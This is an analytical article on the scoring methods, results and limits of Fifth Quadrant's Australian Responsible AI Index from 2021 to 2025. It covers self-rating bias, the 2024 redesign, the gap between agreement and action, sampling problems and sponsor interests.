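Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022* describes how the index was originally scored. Respondents rated their organisation from 0 to 10 on 16 statements, such as having a leadership team clearly accountable for the impact of AI systems. The statements fell into five equally weighted categories: strategy and leadership, governance, people and skills, data and security, and monitoring and review. These ratings made up 75 per cent of the score.

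The other 25 per cent came from how many of 13 actions respondents said their organisation had taken, such as reviewing algorithms for bias or getting legal advice on liability. The total score placed the organisation in one of four maturity levels: Planning (0–49), Initiating (50–64), Developing (65–79) or Maturing (80 and above).

The count of actions was meant to correct for people who rated themselves too highly, but it carried too little weight to do so. Suppose a manager gives her company 10 on every statement, although it has taken only 3 of the 13 actions. The ratings earn all 75 points and the actions earn 3/13 of 25, or about 6, so the company scores 81 and is classed as Maturing. A more modest manager gives his company 6 on every statement, although it has taken 9 of the actions. It earns 45 points for the ratings and 17 for the actions, and its total of 62 puts it two levels lower.

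The average in 2022 was three actions, according to the percentages that Fifth Quadrant published for each one. Under the stated weights, about 6 of the mean 62 points came from actions and the other 56 from self-ratings, so the first Index mostly measured how well managers thought their organisations were doing.

### The results for 2021 and 2022

When the Index was launched, IAG reported that in 2021, 8 per cent of organisations were Maturing, 38 per cent Developing, 34 per cent Initiating and 20 per cent Planning. Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched* reports that only 32 per cent believed they were capable of implementing Responsible AI.

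A year later the mean was still 62, but the Maturing group had shrunk to 3 per cent. The group had 33 respondents in 2021 and 15 in 2022, so each respondent in 2022 accounted for almost 7 percentage points of any result for the group. Fifth Quadrant warned that its figures for this group were "indicative only". The warning matters for the report's argument that Responsible AI has commercial benefits, because its most striking figure was that 77 per cent of Maturing organisations saw a significant competitive advantage in Responsible AI.

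The share of organisations that had taken each of the 13 actions fell, and the average number of actions dropped from 3.8 to 3.0. Since the mean overall score held steady, managers must have rated their organisations more highly. Fifth Quadrant called the fall in actions concerning and suggested that organisations might have realised how hard the work was.

Differences between the two samples are another possible cause. Technology and telecommunications companies were overrepresented in 2022, so Fifth Quadrant reweighted the answers to match the 2021 mix. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees went from the lowest score of any size group in 2021 (58) to the highest in 2022 (64). Small organisations are unlikely to have improved so much in a year while larger ones slipped.

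### The redesign of 2024

Fifth Quadrant then dropped self-ratings from the score. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* scores organisations only on which of 38 practices they have adopted or plan to adopt. The 2025 edition has 45 practices because Fifth Quadrant added some to match the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) scores organisations on practices in five dimensions: accountability and oversight (13 practices), safety and resilience (11), fairness (7), transparency (8), and explainability and contestability (6). An organisation earns 2 points for each practice it has in place, 1 for each it plans to adopt and 0 otherwise. Fifth Quadrant converts the points in each dimension to a mark out of 20 and adds the five marks. The levels for the total score are now Emerging (0–24), Developing (25–49), Implementing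 (50–69) and Leading (70–100).

This design is better because it is harder to exaggerate whether a risk committee exists than how good an organisation's governance is. But the design gives a lot of credit for plans. An organisation that planned all 45 practices and had adopted none would earn half the points in every dimension, for a score of 50. That would place it at the Implementing level, which Fifth Quadrant describes as "actively implementing responsible AI with solid frameworks".

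The equal weighting of the dimensions causes a second problem. Each explainability and contestability practice is worth 3.3 points, while each accountability practice is worth 1.5, only because accountability has more practices. An organisation that had adopted every accountability and safety practice but had no plans for the rest would have 24 practices in place, more than half the list. It would score 40, a level below the organisation that has only made plans.

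The 2024 report gives the share of organisations that had adopted each practice and the share that planned to, which is enough to recalculate the mean score of 44. About 33 of those points came from practices in place and 11 from plans.

### Why the drop from 62 to 44 was not a decline

The mean fell because Fifth Quadrant removed the self-ratings, which had supplied most of the points. It warned in 2024 that most of the data could not be compared with earlier years. The only changes in practices since 2022 that the report marks are increases of 11 or 13 per cent.

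In 2022 the average organisation had taken 23 per cent of the actions on the index's list. In 2024 it had adopted 12 of the 38 practices, according to Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024), which is 32 per cent. The two lists differ, so the higher percentage does not prove that practice improved, but it gives no reason to think that practice got worse.

Later editions of the survey also left out organisations that only intended to start using AI within a year. Those organisations accounted for 11 per cent of respondents in 2022. If anything, leaving them out should have raised the mean.

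The scores for 2024 and 2025 are more comparable, and they barely differ. The average organisation had about 14 of the 45 practices in place in 2025, or 32 per cent, the same share as in 2024. The Leading group grew from 33 respondents to 50, while the Implementing group shrank.

In the 2025 index, the most common practice was keeping full documentation of how an AI system was developed, which 49 per cent of organisations did. Reviewing training data and algorithms for bias, Wallace's main advice on fairness, had been done by 41 per cent. Accountability and oversight was the weakest dimension, at 7 out of 20, and only a quarter of organisations had a clearly designated role responsible for Responsible AI. The least common practice, at 21 per cent, was checking a vendor's performance claims for a system whose workings the buyer cannot see, although about two-thirds of organisations used systems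 from outside vendors.

### The gap between agreement and action

Every edition since 2022 has shown that far more organisations agree with the government's AI Ethics Principles than act on them. A one-page summary of the 2022 results, Fifth Quadrant's *The Responsible AI Index*, pairs a statement about each principle with one relevant action. On average about 82 per cent of respondents agreed with the statements and 24 per cent had taken the actions, a gap of 58 points. (The summary prints the first average as 84 per cent, which fits neither the eight figures above it nor the gap.)

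Some pairs are much better matched than others. For fairness, 79 per cent said they had robust processes to make unfair treatment less likely, but only 26 per cent had reviewed their algorithms for bias, and it is hard to see how the rest could know whether their processes worked. For privacy, 84 per cent said their systems complied with regulations and 24 per cent had hired technical consultants or professionals. That pair shows very little, because a company can comply with privacy law without hiring anyone.

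In 2024 the same kind of comparison gave 78 per cent agreement and 29 per cent action, the second figure being the average share of organisations that had adopted each of eight sample practices. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, said in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that 78 per cent of businesses thought their use of AI was safe and responsible, but that they were right only 29 per cent of the time. The survey did not show that, because nobody had checked whose beliefs were correct. Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, explained the gap more mildly to Western Independent, saying that businesses had not been properly exposed to the practical steps involved.

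The form of the questions probably also explains part of the gap. People tend to agree with flattering statements about their employer, and they may skip items in a long list. But the gap is still large where the two questions cover nearly the same thing. In 2025, 80 per cent of respondents agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI systems, while 36 per cent said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. Some of the others may have an informal process, which a customer would find harder to use.

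### The self-assessment tools

The first Index came with an online tool that let organisations calculate their own scores. Fifth Quadrant released a new version of the tool with the 2025 edition. The government's business website promotes it in *Discover your responsible AI maturity* as a way for companies to compare themselves with others of their size and industry.

Nearly 250 organisations have completed the new version, averaging 44 out of 100, according to Fifth Quadrant's 2026 article *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Fifth Quadrant argues that 44 is "a fair reading of the national picture" because it is within a point of the 2025 survey result.

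The rest of the results make that doubtful:

| | 2025 survey | Self-assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 43 | 44 |
| Emerging | 17% | 31% |
| Leading | 12% | 21% |
| Weakest dimension | Accountability and oversight (7/20) | Fairness (7/20) |
| Had engaged business leaders on Responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Own rating of ability to build or use AI responsibly | 7.4/10 | 5.9/10 |

The tool's users were much more likely to be at either end of the scale, and they had different strengths and weaknesses. Two different groups can have the same average by chance. The users also chose to assess themselves, so they probably include many organisations that already took responsible AI seriously and many that worried they had done too little.

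Both sources do show that few organisations have controls for AI that acts with some independence. Only 17 per cent of the tool's users had oversight measures suited to the self-learning or autonomous nature of their systems, compared with 23 per cent in the 2025 survey. Among the tool's users, 20 per cent had robust processes for detecting problems such as model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as conditions change, and 21 per cent had a way for the public to seek redress if an AI system harmed them.

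### What the survey cannot show

All four editions depend on what managers said about their own organisations. The respondents had developed the AI strategy or had significant influence over it, so they were partly assessing their own work. Nobody inspected an AI system or asked for documents. Respondents had an incentive to look good, so the reported figures for practices in place are more likely to be too high than too low.

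Fifth Quadrant recruited respondents through an online panel for business surveys. Panels are a cheap way to reach executives, but their members are not a random sample of Australian managers. Results for single industries are especially unreliable because they often rest on about 50 respondents. Fifth Quadrant described retail and hospitality as lagging in 2024 and named retail among the leaders in 2025.

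An organisation can also earn full points for a practice that fails. For example, a hospital could have reviewed the training data of the health algorithm in Wallace's article and missed its fault.

A low score is not always a bad sign. A company that uses AI only to summarise meetings has little need for 45 practices. In 2025, organisations with many higher-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, averaged 58, while those with few or none averaged 34. The Index does not adjust for how risky an organisation's uses of AI are, so its mean cannot show how many organisations have too few safeguards for the AI they use.

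### Who had an interest in the results

Ethical AI Advisory sold advice on AI ethics, and the index's first design gave organisations points for buying such advice. One of the 13 actions was "Consulted specialists in ethical AI", worth about 2 points. Two more were hiring technical and non-technical consultants or professionals. The 2022 summary listed using external specialists and advisers as a mark of more mature organisations and invited readers to contact Gradient Institute about training. The later editions still give credit for consulting experts on Responsible AI. Giving this credit is defensible, since outside advice often helps, but a firm that sold such advice should not have decided to award points for it.

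Wallace still co-owns the Index's intellectual property with Fifth Quadrant, according to the 2024 and 2025 reports, but they do not state whether she earns money from it. Fifth Quadrant uses the results to advertise its Responsible AI services. It also runs a monthly survey of small and medium businesses for the Index's current sponsor, according to the National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026).

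IAG, which had helped found Gradient, sponsored the first two editions, joined by Telstra in 2021 and the toll-road company Transurban in 2022. When IAG announced the 2021 results, it promoted its own system for predicting which cars are write-offs as an example of Responsible AI. A draft of the 2022 report included a page on the same system, but the published version did not.

There is no sign that sponsors softened the findings. The survey put 3 per cent of organisations in its top level, which does not flatter the companies that paid for it. However, poor results help firms that sell training or advice. When the 2021 results came out, Gradient's chief executive recommended training for engineers, executives and boards, which both Gradient and Wallace's firm offered.

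The published method is a better reason to trust the index. Fifth Quadrant printed its questions, weights and sample sizes, so outsiders can find the flaws in the scoring. It also replaced the self-ratings, the weakest part of the design, even though the new results could no longer be compared with earlier ones and the headline score fell sharply.

*Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), a brief to the minister from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, said the department would use the Index "as a measure of success" for existing and new policies. The new formula made that difficult, because the department could no longer compare the overall score with 2022. The 2025 edition offered a fairer test of policy. About eight months after the Voluntary AI Safety Standard was released, 33 per cent of respondents said their organisations had it in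 place, yet the average share of practices in place had hardly moved since 2024. Either most of these organisations already followed much of the standard, or they had adopted it mainly on paper.
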